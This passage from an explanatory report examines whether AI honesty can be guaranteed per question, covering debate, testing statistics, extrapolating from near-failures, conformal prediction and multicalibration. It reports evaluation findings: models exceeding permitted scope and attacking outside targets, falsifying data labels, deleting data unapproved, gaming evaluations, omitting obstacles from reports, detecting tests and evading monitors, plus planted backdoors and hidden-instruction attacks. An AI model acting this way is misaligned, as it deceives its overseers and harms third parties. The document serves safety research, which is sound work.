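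They also suggest ways to extend the methods. One is to apply something like online training to candidate actions before the system carries any of them out. Debates would evaluate the candidates, and developers could correct the system before a bad action does harm. Generating many candidates might reduce the risk further.

The risk of a bad action depends on how the system chooses among candidate actions. Suppose it generates 20 candidates, each with an independent 1% chance of being bad. If debates always rank bad candidates last, the system takes a bad action only when all 20 are bad, which practically never happens. If the debates all make the same mistake and rank bad candidates first, the system takes a bad action whenever at least one candidate is bad, which happens about 18% of the time. The κε bound is close to this, at 20%, because choosing one of 20 candidates makes any particular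 action at most 20 times as likely as before.

Screening can therefore make the system much safer or much more dangerous, even though the error rate among candidates is the same. Buhl and colleagues think screening might be enough to keep the error rate from drifting in use, but they expect it to provide only part of the case that the remaining errors cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

They also hope that judges err less often where mistakes are more severe, which could have a large effect. Suppose 1% of decisions would cost $1 million if wrong, the rest would cost $100, and the average error rate is 1%.

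| How the errors fall | Average loss per decision |
|---|---|
| The error on severe decisions is 0.01%, with the rest on ordinary ones | About $2 |
| The error is 1% on both kinds | About $101 |
| Every severe decision is wrong and every ordinary one is right | $10,000 |

The overall error rate is the same in every row, so developers cannot use it to tell which row describes the real system. They would need evidence about severe decisions in particular. People may well take more care over these decisions, but the decisions can also be rare and unfamiliar, and judges may get little feedback on whether they were right. A severe flaw can also look trivial, such as a missing check in a payment system that could lead to large financial losses.

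Buhl and colleagues also hope that methods for finding the circumstances in which a model would behave differently could produce training data much closer to real use. This would lower κ in the bound above and could make average-case guarantees useful in settings where they currently offer no protection, provided the methods do not miss the rare circumstances that matter most.

### What developers argued in 2026

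In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for its behaviour). OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that AI would be hard to assess as rigorously as aviation or nuclear power.

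The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines that combine rates with responses to single cases. They call for tracking how often models recognise that they are being tested, with thresholds for blocking further work. They also recommend live monitoring with high recall, which means detecting a large share of misaligned actions. An alert can notify the person on call and automatically pause the affected run before it causes harm.

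The pause responds to an individual action, which an average error rate cannot identify. But the monitor's recall is also an average, so a monitor that catches 99% of known misaligned actions may miss one particular kind every time. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, so they do not by themselves support a claim about what a model will do in deployment.

By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) was also describing safeguards for deployment. It states that the company cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so during research it relies heavily on security and sandboxing (restricting what a model can access). Frontier training runs have no live internet access, and OpenAI has its strongest models try to break out of the containment. This argument does not depend on the model being honest on every question. The containment is meant to limit what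 any one failure can do, like the isolated datacentre in the safety case sketch. It must therefore work in every case that matters, including those the test attacks did not find.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separates pervasive misalignment from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in particular circumstances. This distinction is close to the one between spread and concentrated errors. The report claims that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". It claims that the expected harm from context-dependent misalignment is low and that catastrophic harm from it is likely to be mitigated. It treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. It also warns that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

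These are mostly judgements about what the model is like and how well the safeguards work, not measured error rates. "Very unlikely" here expresses confidence that the model lacks a certain kind of misalignment, not that it gives harmful answers to only a small share of questions. The report also argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. If a model could never carry out a harmful plan undetected, developers would not need to know what might prompt it to try. That would cover individual cases without a guarantee of honesty in each one, but only as far as the judgement about the model's abilities is right.

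In its February 2026 sabotage report, Anthropic said it expected "narrowly-targeted bad behaviours" to be especially difficult to catch, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. The example given was a backdoor that someone had planted by tampering with the training data.

Outside scrutiny of the August argument has been limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed it for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it redacted nothing. Reviewers who see only the report can check whether its conclusions follow from the evidence presented, but they cannot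 search the underlying transcripts for a rare failure that the company missed.

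## What can tests show about individual questions?

The theorems above do not limit a trained policy's error on each question, but developers can test the policy directly. Random testing measures the average error over the distribution the testers draw from, while asking one question many times measures e(x) for that question. Testers can extrapolate from rare failures or search for new failures to learn about questions they have not asked.

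### What a random sample proves

Suppose testers draw 3,000 questions independently from μ and get no false answers. If the average error were 0.1% or more, this would happen less than 5% of the time, because 0.999 to the power of 3,000 is just under 0.05. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the average error is below 0.1%. In general, if none of n answers is false, the upper limit on the average error is about 3/n at the same confidence. A single false answer among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

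Even for the distribution μ, this still allows a policy that concentrates its lies on particular questions. The table assumes 10 million equally likely questions and a policy that always lies on a fixed set of them.

| Questions in the fixed set | Average error | Chance that 3,000 random questions miss them all |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1% | Less than 1 in a trillion |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 74% |
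| 100 | 0.001% | 97% |
| 1 | 0.00001% | 99.97% |

Graders also have to recognise the false answers. If they notice only half of them, whatever the subject, the limit doubles to 0.2%. If they never notice one kind of false answer, the only limit on that kind is how often its subject comes up. This is a problem for oversight games, which exist because people cannot check some answers. Testers often use questions with known answers instead, such as programming problems, but the limit then applies only to those questions.

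If testers ask one question 3,000 times and every answer is correct, they can conclude with 95% confidence that e(x) is below 0.1% for that question, in that wording. Establishing the same limit for all 10 million questions at once, with the same confidence, would take about 19,000 correct answers to each, or 190 billion in total.

Repetition is more useful for finding out how errors are distributed. Suppose testers ask 300 random questions ten times each, using the spread and concentrated policies from earlier, which both err 1% of the time over 10,000 questions. Each policy gives about 30 false answers. The spread policy's errors fall on about 29 different questions, while the concentrated policy's fall on about three, each wrong all ten times. The testers can tell the policies apart, although they have found only about three of the 100 questions in the fixed set. Their sample also has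 a 5% chance of containing none of the 100.

### What debate experiments measure

Most debate experiments measure how often a judge reaches the right verdict. The results are evidence about the reward that debate training would give, not about e(x) for a trained policy. They still matter for individual questions, because training would reward a lie on any question where judges favour the false answer.

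In the newest experiment, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 pairs of true and false claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers divided 507 human judges among five conditions. Reading a debate about the claim they were judging raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In consultancy, where a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. Combining several judges' votes, with more weight for confident judges, gave the highest accuracy, 65.3%.

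With about 100 people in each condition and 100 pairs of claims, each pair received about one judgement per condition. That is enough to estimate average accuracy, but not to identify a claim that judges nearly always get wrong. Twenty judgements per pair would usually be enough to identify one. If judges erred 10% of the time on every pair, ten or more of the 20 verdicts would be wrong on fewer than one pair in 100,000, so that many errors would point to a real problem with the pair. But collecting 20 judgements per pair would take 2,000 judges per condition.

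The judges' own confidence gave some information about whether an individual verdict was correct. Across two of the conditions, 61.3% of all verdicts were correct, compared with 75.0% of those in which judges reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 27.6% of verdicts reached that level of confidence.

The same paper shows how an average can hide opposite changes. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 acted as judges, with instructions to start from either a true or a false general belief about each topic. Debate hardly changed their overall accuracy, which went from 52.3% to 50.8%, but judges with true beliefs improved from 91.4% to 93.4%, while those with false beliefs fell from 13.1% to 8.1%.

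Results also depend on the judge's ability. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a procedure in which two AI advisers work through their disagreement together. The cooperative procedure did better than debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge, but worse by 3.7% and 2.8% with two stronger judges.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports a judge's performance separately on right and wrong solutions to 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles, all with answers that a program can check. One model proposes a solution, a second agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges. The judge's score gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong solutions. Compared with consultancy, debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and made no measurable difference in the other two. In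 the three pairings where the score rose, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right solutions it rejected stayed about the same.

Debate helped only when the second model was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the second model's objections instead of summarising them. Developers can measure both conditions before relying on debate. The researchers tested only five pairings, so they treat this pattern as a hypothesis. It also predicts only which pairings will benefit from debate, not which problems debate will help them solve.

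Earlier experiments also focused on average accuracy. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19 as true or false and defined accuracy as the percentage of correct judgements. The mixed results described earlier come partly from two 2024 experiments, one by Khan and colleagues, who hid a text from the judge, and one by Kenton and colleagues, who tested debates without a hidden text. Khan and colleagues also found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. Arnesen and colleagues, also in 2024, improved judges' accuracy by training a debater against copies of itself. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also describes a 2024 consultancy experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

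### What published honesty rates count

System cards, the safety documents that developers publish with new models, report rates for trained policies. Many of these count misleading reports or harmful actions, which are not the same as false answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives exact counts for several tests:

- Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave Astra a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models and counted the runs in which it falsified data labels. In some runs, the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm that welfare.
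- The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult simulated hacking challenges and counted attacks on targets outside the permitted scope. These included submitting malicious code to open-source projects under false identities.
- OpenAI had Astra redo the final turn of 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval.

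| Test | Count | Rate | 95% range, if runs are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsified labels, ordinary prompt | 17 of 10,000 | 0.17% | 0.10% to 0.27% |
| Falsified labels, harm explained | 0 of 20,000 | 0% | Below 0.015% |
| Out-of-scope attacks, internet access not mentioned | 60 of 499 | 12% | 9% to 15% |
| Out-of-scope attacks, internet access ruled out | 2 of 500 | 0.4% | 0.05% to 1.4% |
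| Serious flags in simulated coding tasks | 34 of 54,218 | 0.063% | 0.04% to 0.09% |

Apollo's test resembles asking one question 10,000 times, so it gives a precise rate for one task and very little information about others. OpenAI's simulation resembles asking many questions once each, so it estimates an average over the company's internal coding work but not the rate on any one task. In the hacking challenges, ruling out internet access reduced the rate by a factor of 30, which shows how much the wording can matter.

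The simulation also provides another example of an average that hides a change in the opposite direction. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, received 73 serious flags on the same tasks, more than twice as many as Astra. Astra also received less serious flags on fewer tasks (13.62%, down from 19.46%), but it was flagged more often for searching for credentials. Similarly, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model as broadly comparable to Opus 5 on standard safety evaluations. In longer conversations, Opus 5.5 did better on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations.

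The number of different scenarios tested can matter more than the number of runs. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, measured how often they exploit gaps in an evaluation to score well without completing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 across 25 scenarios. Even if a model never cheated in 25 randomly chosen scenarios, testers could conclude with 95% confidence only that it cheats in fewer than about 11% of such scenarios, and running the same 25 more often would not lower that figure.

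An error rate also depends on how testers count refusals to answer. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often on factual questions than Mythos 5, and so gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Suppose one model answers 500 of 1,000 questions and gets 50 wrong, while its successor answers 800 and gets 72 wrong. Errors fall from 10% to 9% of answers given but rise from 5% to 7.2% of all questions.

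Some dishonest answers don't add to e(x). Anthropic found a "surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Such an answer misrepresents the model's confidence even if it happens to be correct.

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in the test than in ordinary use. Apollo found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting, and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. OpenAI repeated its comparison of Astra and Sol without the coding tasks on which either model had mentioned a test, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. But this doesn't rule out that the models recognised other tests without saying so.

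Newer models mention tests more often. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI saw more signs of awareness of being tested in GPT-6.2 Astra, which was also more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes the same trend towards test awareness in Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic says this trend makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

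### Extrapolating from near-failures

A policy that answers every test question correctly may still have had a small chance of answering some of them falsely. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such chances to forecast failures that have not yet happened. They estimate the probability that each test question produces a certain bad output, which is e(x) if that output is a false answer. They then use the highest probabilities in the sample to forecast the highest probability among many more questions.

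Suppose the highest e(x) is typically 0.0001, or 10⁻⁴, among 100 questions and 0.001, or 10⁻³, among 1,000. The magnitude of the exponent has fallen from 4 to 3, which is three-quarters of its earlier value. The method assumes it will shrink by the same factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold.

| Number of questions | Exponent | Highest e(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4 | 0.01% (measured) |
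| 1,000 | −3 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | −2.25 | 0.56% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | −1.69 | 2.1% (forecast) |
| 1 million | −1.27 | 5.4% (forecast) |
| 10 million | −0.95 | 11% (forecast) |

Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest values in the sample. They justify this with extreme-value theory, which describes how the largest values in big samples behave. Under fairly general conditions, those values follow one of three patterns, and they assume the one called the Gumbel distribution.

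The main test used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, Jones and colleagues forecast the highest probability of a specific harmful output for any single request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If these figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average (geometric mean).

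A second test used multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The average error in the forecast probability was 0.05. It rose to 0.14 on the questions where developers would most need a forecast, those where the model had not favoured the bad action under any instructions in the sample.

The method can also forecast the chance of at least one bad output across many questions, which can be high even when no single question looks dangerous.

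Jones and colleagues assume that test questions and later questions come from the same distribution, and they forecast for at most a thousand times as many questions as they test. Their method also requires the sample to include questions that are similar to the worst ones but less extreme. The concentrated policy breaks this condition, because a sample that misses its fixed set contains only zeros, which leave nothing to extrapolate. For the same reason, tests could miss a backdoor that responds only to one exact phrase. Even an accurate forecast of the highest e(x) doesn't identify the question that produces it.

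OpenAI also presents its simulation of coding tasks as a forecast of how common misbehaviour will be in work similar to past work. The forecast does not extrapolate to rarer cases.

### Searching for failures

Testers can also search for false answers instead of waiting for them to turn up in a random sample. In an early example, *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Ziegler and colleagues trained a classifier to block story continuations in which someone gets hurt. Contractors searched for injuries it missed, and the researchers retrained it on those examples. Contractors using a search tool could still find new failures after the retraining, but finding one took them 26 minutes instead of 13.

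AI models now do much of the searching. For Astra, OpenAI used attackers that read the model's replies and adjusted their approach over several turns. It counted the model as successful only if it withstood every attempt. OpenAI had not used some of these attackers in training, because a model can learn to resist familiar attacks without becoming more robust in general.

Gray Swan tested Astra with 1,810 attacks that hid instructions in material an AI agent would read. Over 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance of at least one success was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for Sol. An 8.5% chance could mean that each attempt has about a 0.6% chance of working in every scenario, or that attacks always work in 8.5% of scenarios and never in the rest. The success rate on the first attempt would distinguish these cases, because it would be about 0.6% in the first and 8.5% in the second.

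A search can also miss something that exists. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation. OpenAI later planted vulnerable services near similar hacking problems to see whether its models would attack them. Sol did so in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI warned that this result did not show that Astra would respect every boundary, and Astra did attack out-of-scope targets in the UK institute's challenges. The institute does not yet know how much Astra's suspicion that the targets were simulated influenced its behavior.

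Jones and colleagues point out that an optimiser may find a failure too rare ever to come up in use, or miss a common one because it tries the wrong kind of input or stops before finding the worst input. Forecasts can help to direct a search. When Jones and colleagues used them to choose between a cheap AI attacker and a more capable but expensive one, they picked the better option in 63% of settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the attacker that won more often.

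A search that finds no failure is more reassuring the more likely it was to find one if it existed. Suppose developers think there is a 50% chance that a model has some hidden failure. If their search would find such a failure 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 9%. If it would find the failure only 30% of the time, the probability falls to about 41%.

Developers can estimate a search's success rate by planting failures in copies of the model. If searchers find all 30 planted failures, the developers can be 95% confident that the search misses fewer than about 10% of failures of that type. This estimate may not apply to a real failure, which may be of a type that nobody thought to plant.

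No number of failed searches for a lie gives a bound that holds for every question. If a policy has passed every test, a second policy could give the same answers except for a lie on one question that nobody tried. It would pass the same tests but always lie on that question. Developers who want to rule out such a policy need to know something about the model besides its answers to the test questions.

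### What knowledge of the model would add

A test on one question can show that a model will answer others correctly, if developers have the right knowledge of the model's structure. Suppose they could prove that the model's verdict on a program never depends on the comments in the code, which don't affect how the program runs. If the verdict on one version was correct, the model would also be correct on every version that differs only in its comments, even one with a comment containing a secret phrase that someone had planted as a trigger.

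The limit λ described earlier, on how much errors can differ within a group of questions, would similarly let tests of one question bound the error on the others, although testing alone cannot establish λ. If repeated testing puts e(x) below 0.1% on one question and λ is 2 percentage points, the error on every question in the group is below 2.1%.

Partial knowledge of a model's internals could still improve a search for questions it answers falsely. If developers found internal activity that usually accompanies false answers, they could look for questions that produce it even when the answers are correct. This activity could guide the search when the answers alone show no sign of a problem.

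A model's written reasoning is the most widely used evidence of how it works, but it is becoming less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra controls what it writes better than Sol does, and can complete more tasks without writing any reasoning. Astra also sometimes evaded monitoring when instructed to. Even when the reasoning is visible, it can be a poor guide to what the model will do. In a subset of the UK institute's test transcripts chosen as especially likely to show violations, Astra considered the permitted scope every time but often went on to exceed it.

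OpenAI is investigating monitors that read a model's internal activations. Such a monitor could flag a particular answer as the model produces it. To support a claim about untested questions, developers would also have to explain why the monitor must flag every false answer.

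## Can honesty be guaranteed for groups of questions?

Tests alone cannot rule out a lie on a question nobody has asked, but developers can sort questions into groups, such as one for each code library, and use tests to try to limit the error rate in every group, not just the overall rate. Statisticians have studied the same problem in conformal prediction, a method that gives a set of possible answers guaranteed to contain the correct one at a chosen rate.

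### Coverage on average and for each question

Suppose an AI system scores how well each verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", fits a pull request. Developers take 999 pull requests whose right verdicts they know and record the score of the right verdict on each. For a new pull request, they keep every verdict whose score equals or exceeds at least 50 of those 999 scores. This set may contain one verdict, both or neither.

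If the new pull request comes from the same distribution as the others, the score of its correct verdict is equally likely to have any rank among all 1,000 scores. So the correct verdict falls among the lowest 50, and drops out of the set, at most 5% of the time. This holds even if the scores are poor, but a system with poor scores will keep both verdicts more often.

Write C(x) for the set of answers kept on question x. Marginal coverage means that

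Pr[C(x) contains L(x)] ≥ 1 − ε when x is a random draw from μ.

Conditional coverage means that

Pr[C(x) contains L(x)] ≥ 1 − δ for every question x.

These conditions closely match average-case and per-question honesty, but here the probability also accounts for chance in which 999 examples the developers sampled. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, illustrate the difference with a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The predictions can be right for 95% of patients but still wrong for every patient under 25.

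Vovk (2012) found a milder gap in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* when applying the method to a spam filter with a target error of 5%. Over eight random splits of the data, the average error was 5.75%, but it was 3.64% on ordinary email and 9.06% on spam. When Vovk set a separate threshold for each kind of message, the errors were 5.10% and 5.15%.

### Why a sample cannot protect every question

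Separate thresholds work for two kinds of message because the sample contains many examples of each. Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2012, *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*) proved that no similar guarantee is possible for each individual input if the method must work for all distributions and each input has probability zero, as when inputs vary continuously.

For yes-or-no questions, the proof is by contradiction. Suppose a method guarantees 95% coverage on every question but leaves out "no" more than 5% of the time on some set of questions. We can choose a part of that set so small that the sample will almost certainly miss it. Now suppose a second world differs from the first only in that "no" is the right answer to every question in that part. The sample almost certainly looks the same in both worlds, so the method leaves out "no" about as often in the second world, which violates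 the guarantee.

To keep the promise in every possible world, the method must include "no" at least 95% of the time on almost every question, and the same holds for "yes". So it must reply "yes or no" at least 90% of the time, even on easy questions.

Real questions have positive probability, but usually too little to help. If developers sample 100,000 of 10 million equally likely questions, any particular question has a 99% chance of being absent from the sample. By the same argument, the method must keep both answers at least 89% of the time. Vovk notes that a method can give useful answers about x if it has seen x often enough. But to rule out any answer at the 5% level, it needs at least 19 earlier examples of x, which would take 190 million draws on average to collect.

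Barber and colleagues tried a weaker goal, limiting the error in every group that makes up at least a fraction m of questions, without specifying the groups. An average error of ε guarantees an error of at most ε/m in each such group (the κε bound from earlier, with κ = 1/m). An average error of 0.5% therefore guarantees at most 5% error in every group that makes up at least 10% of questions. Barber and colleagues proved that, for numerical predictions from continuous inputs, no method that works for all distributions can do substantially better than lowering the average error in this way.

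### Assumptions that help

Developers who know only a policy's results on a sample cannot certify each of its answers. The policy may still be honest, and some per-question guarantees are still possible. The guarantee in doubly-efficient debate, for example, comes from the rules of the game and does not depend on a sample.

A guarantee learned from a sample needs an assumption that connects the sampled questions to the others. Lei and Wasserman assume that the distribution of answers changes gradually between similar inputs. Under this assumption, coverage on each input approaches the target as the sample grows. For honesty, the limit λ described earlier, on how much errors can differ within a group, provides a similar connection. A planted trigger phrase would violate either assumption, since adding one phrase to a question changes the answer completely.

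For some mathematical problems, the answer to any hard question can be worked out from the answers to several random ones, so a low enough average error is sufficient. One example is computing the permanent, a quantity defined for a matrix, over a large finite field.

Developers can also seek a weaker guarantee. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) explains an approach due to Gibbs and colleagues. Exact coverage on every question is equivalent to correct coverage under every possible reweighting of the questions. No method can achieve that from a finite sample, but a method can aim for correct coverage under a limited family of reweightings. If one of these counts only database questions, for example, the result is a guarantee for that group. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists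 this approach, along with separate guarantees for groups or for labels, among the ways to partly avoid the impossibility results.

### One hundred named groups

Suppose the 10 million questions from earlier examples fall into 100 groups of 100,000, and the policy's average error is 1%. That error can be distributed across the groups in different ways.

| How the errors fall | Highest error in any group | Within a 5% limit for each group? |
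|---|---|---|
| Every answer in one group is false | 100% | No |
| 5% of answers are false in each of 20 groups | 5% | Yes |
| The same 1,000 questions in each group always get false answers | 1% | Yes |

A 5% limit for each group rules out a policy that always lies about the payment library, if that library is one of the groups. The limit still allows up to 5,000 questions in a group to get a false answer every time. One such question adds 0.001 percentage points to its group's error, so developers would have to set the limit below 0.001% to rule it out.

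Checking the 5% limit for one group takes fairly few questions. If 59 random questions from the group produce no false answers, developers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 5%. With 100 groups, however, some bad ones are likely to pass by luck. If every group had an error rate of exactly 5%, about five would pass. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), which concerns models that may decline to answer, addresses the same problem with a stricter test for each group. To be 95% confident about all 100 groups at once, developers would need 149 questions without a false answer from each, or 14,900 in total. A group with a 1% error rate would pass this test only about 22% of the time, so in practice developers would take larger samples and allow a few errors.

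The number of examples needed from each group grows slowly as groups are added. With 10,000 groups, it would be 238. Rare groups require more draws if developers can only sample from μ. They would need about 1.5 million draws to get 149 examples from a group that makes up 0.01% of questions.

The list of groups can also become too rich. Barber and colleagues measure richness by the VC dimension, the largest number of questions from which the groups can pick out every possible subset. A list of 100 groups has a VC dimension of at most 6, because picking out every subset of seven questions takes 128 groups. If the VC dimension is small compared with the number of sampled questions in the rarest group, a method can protect all the listed groups and still give nearly the best possible predictions of its type. If the VC dimension is more than about twice the sample size, the guarantee can worsen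 predictions as much as a guarantee for every large group, listed or not, would.

Studies of language models' factual answers show these trade-offs. In one test, *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) calibrated two methods on a combined set of questions about inventions and landmarks. Both methods reached the target on average, but only the one that adapted to each prompt came close to it in each category. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) sets thresholds for deciding which claims in a response to keep. With many small groups, coverage within groups was close to the target on average over 100 runs but varied widely from run to run. Merging similar groups made coverage steadier, but it slightly missed the target in some groups.

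### Confidence that holds within each group

A system that reports its confidence can give users another kind of protection. Its confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are correct, so that about 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are right. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration, which requires calibration within every group on a list, where groups may overlap. Among the answers in each group given with confidence v, the share that are correct must be within a tolerance τ of v, apart from a small fraction of cases.

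In the 100-group example, assigning 99% confidence to every answer would be calibrated overall. If all the false answers were about the payment library and the library was on the list, multicalibration would require confidence near zero for answers about that library. If the false answers were scattered evenly, assigning 99% to every answer would satisfy multicalibration, even though some questions might always get a false answer.

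The algorithm starts from any set of confidence scores. It looks for a group and a confidence level at which the scores are wrong by more than τ, moves those scores towards the observed accuracy, and repeats. The sample it needs is at most proportional to

log(number of groups) / (τ^5.5 · m^1.5),

where m is the mass of the rarest group. Going from 100 groups to 10,000 doubles this, while making the rarest group 100 times rarer multiplies it by 1,000. If each of the 10 million questions were its own group, multicalibration would amount to knowing the right confidence for every question. The logarithm would be only 3.5 times as large as with 100 equal groups, but the factor for rarity would be about 32 million times as large. The running time also grows in proportion to the number of groups.

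Later work has found more efficient methods and limits on how far they can improve. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that the number of examples needed grows roughly as 1/τ³ if the list of groups may grow as the tolerance τ shrinks. For a fixed list of groups, it grows only as 1/τ², as it does for ordinary calibration. At τ = 1%, ignoring constants and logarithms, 1/τ³ is a million examples and 1/τ² is 10,000. The 1/τ³ result weights each group's error by its mass (the group's share of the examples), so a group of mass 1% could have entirely wrong confidence scores and still meet the 1% tolerance. Holding the error within that group to 5% would require τ = 0.05%, for which 1/τ³ is 8 billion.

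Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, tested the approach on answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. They began with confidence scores that were multicalibrated by topic. On computer-security questions, scores between 70% and 80% looked accurate overall. But splitting the answers by the model's written reasoning showed that the scores were much too high for one group and much too low for another, and these errors had cancelled out.

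| Computer-security answers | Average confidence | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| All | 76.1% | 74.7% |
| Reasoning considered several plausible answers | 75.6% | 50.0% |
| Other reasoning | 76.4% | 90.6% |

These figures imply that about 39% of the answers belonged to the less accurate subgroup. Fedorova and colleagues then added groups based on features of the reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim. On four question-answering benchmarks, this reduced the average squared error of the confidence scores by between 4.5% and 15.0% compared with using topics alone. The model's answers and error rate stayed the same. Developers could use the better scores to add warnings or withhold doubtful answers. Fedorova and colleagues do not use the scores as a training reward, because that could train the model to change what it writes.

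### Predictions that pass every test on a list

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) starts from a list of tests instead of a list of groups. For example, a medical board might audit a program that predicts whether patients will survive five years. The board receives patient files with either the real outcomes or outcomes drawn at random from the program's predictions. The program satisfies outcome indistinguishability if no test on the list can tell the two apart by more than a small margin τ. The estimator in prover-estimator debate has to meet a similar condition.

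The guarantee depends on what the tests can use. If they have access only to the files and outcomes, it is equivalent to accurate average predictions within a related list of groups. If they also have access to the program's prediction for each patient, it is equivalent to multicalibration. In both cases, there is a suitable program whose size grows only in proportion to 1/τ² and to the size of the tests. Tests that can also query the program about other patients, or read its code, are much harder to satisfy. For tests that can make queries, the program constructed by Dwork and colleagues grows exponentially in 1/τ². They also show that, under plausible assumptions about computational hardness, no construction can keep the program's size polynomial for either of these stronger kinds of test.

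A program can pass every efficient test and still be wrong about every individual, like the estimator that gave each of ten modules a 90% chance of being free of bugs. For example, it could give every patient a 50% chance of survival if half are certain to survive, half are certain to die, and no efficient test can distinguish the two groups.

### Training on the worst group

Developers can also use worst-group training, which scores a policy by its average payoff on the listed group where it does worst. With a shortfall of 0.001 and a payoff gap of 0.1, a policy from ordinary debate training could lie on every question in a group that makes up 1% of the question distribution. Under worst-group training, the same shortfall would limit the error in every group to 1%, provided honest answers had the same average payoff in each group.

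Training that maximizes the lowest group payoff can leave lies in other groups uncorrected. Suppose honest answers earn 0.9 on database questions and 0.8 on the hardest group. A policy that lies on every database question earns 0.8 there, so its lowest group payoff stays the same and training does not correct it. *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability* (2021) avoids this problem by requiring the policy's loss in each listed group above a minimum mass to be close to the lowest loss that any available policy could achieve in that group.

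The required sample size again depends on how many groups there are and how rare they are. If developers can sample from each of k groups directly, they need a sample of roughly (d + k)/τ², according to *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023), where d now measures the complexity of the available policies and τ is the permitted excess error. Protecting 100 groups increases the sample about as much as raising d by 100. If developers can sample only from the overall distribution, rarity matters more. For cases where each group has a policy that makes no errors on it, *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (2026) gives a formula for the sample size that grows roughly as 1/m, where m is the probability mass of the rarest group, so halving m about doubles the sample. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (2026) proves that every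 learner needs a sample that grows with the complexity of the list of groups.

Good results on training data may not carry over to new questions. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that worst-group training alone failed in large networks. The networks could fit all the training data perfectly, so they did equally well on every group in training, but they still did badly on new examples from some groups. Limiting the networks' weights more strongly, or stopping training early, raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks.

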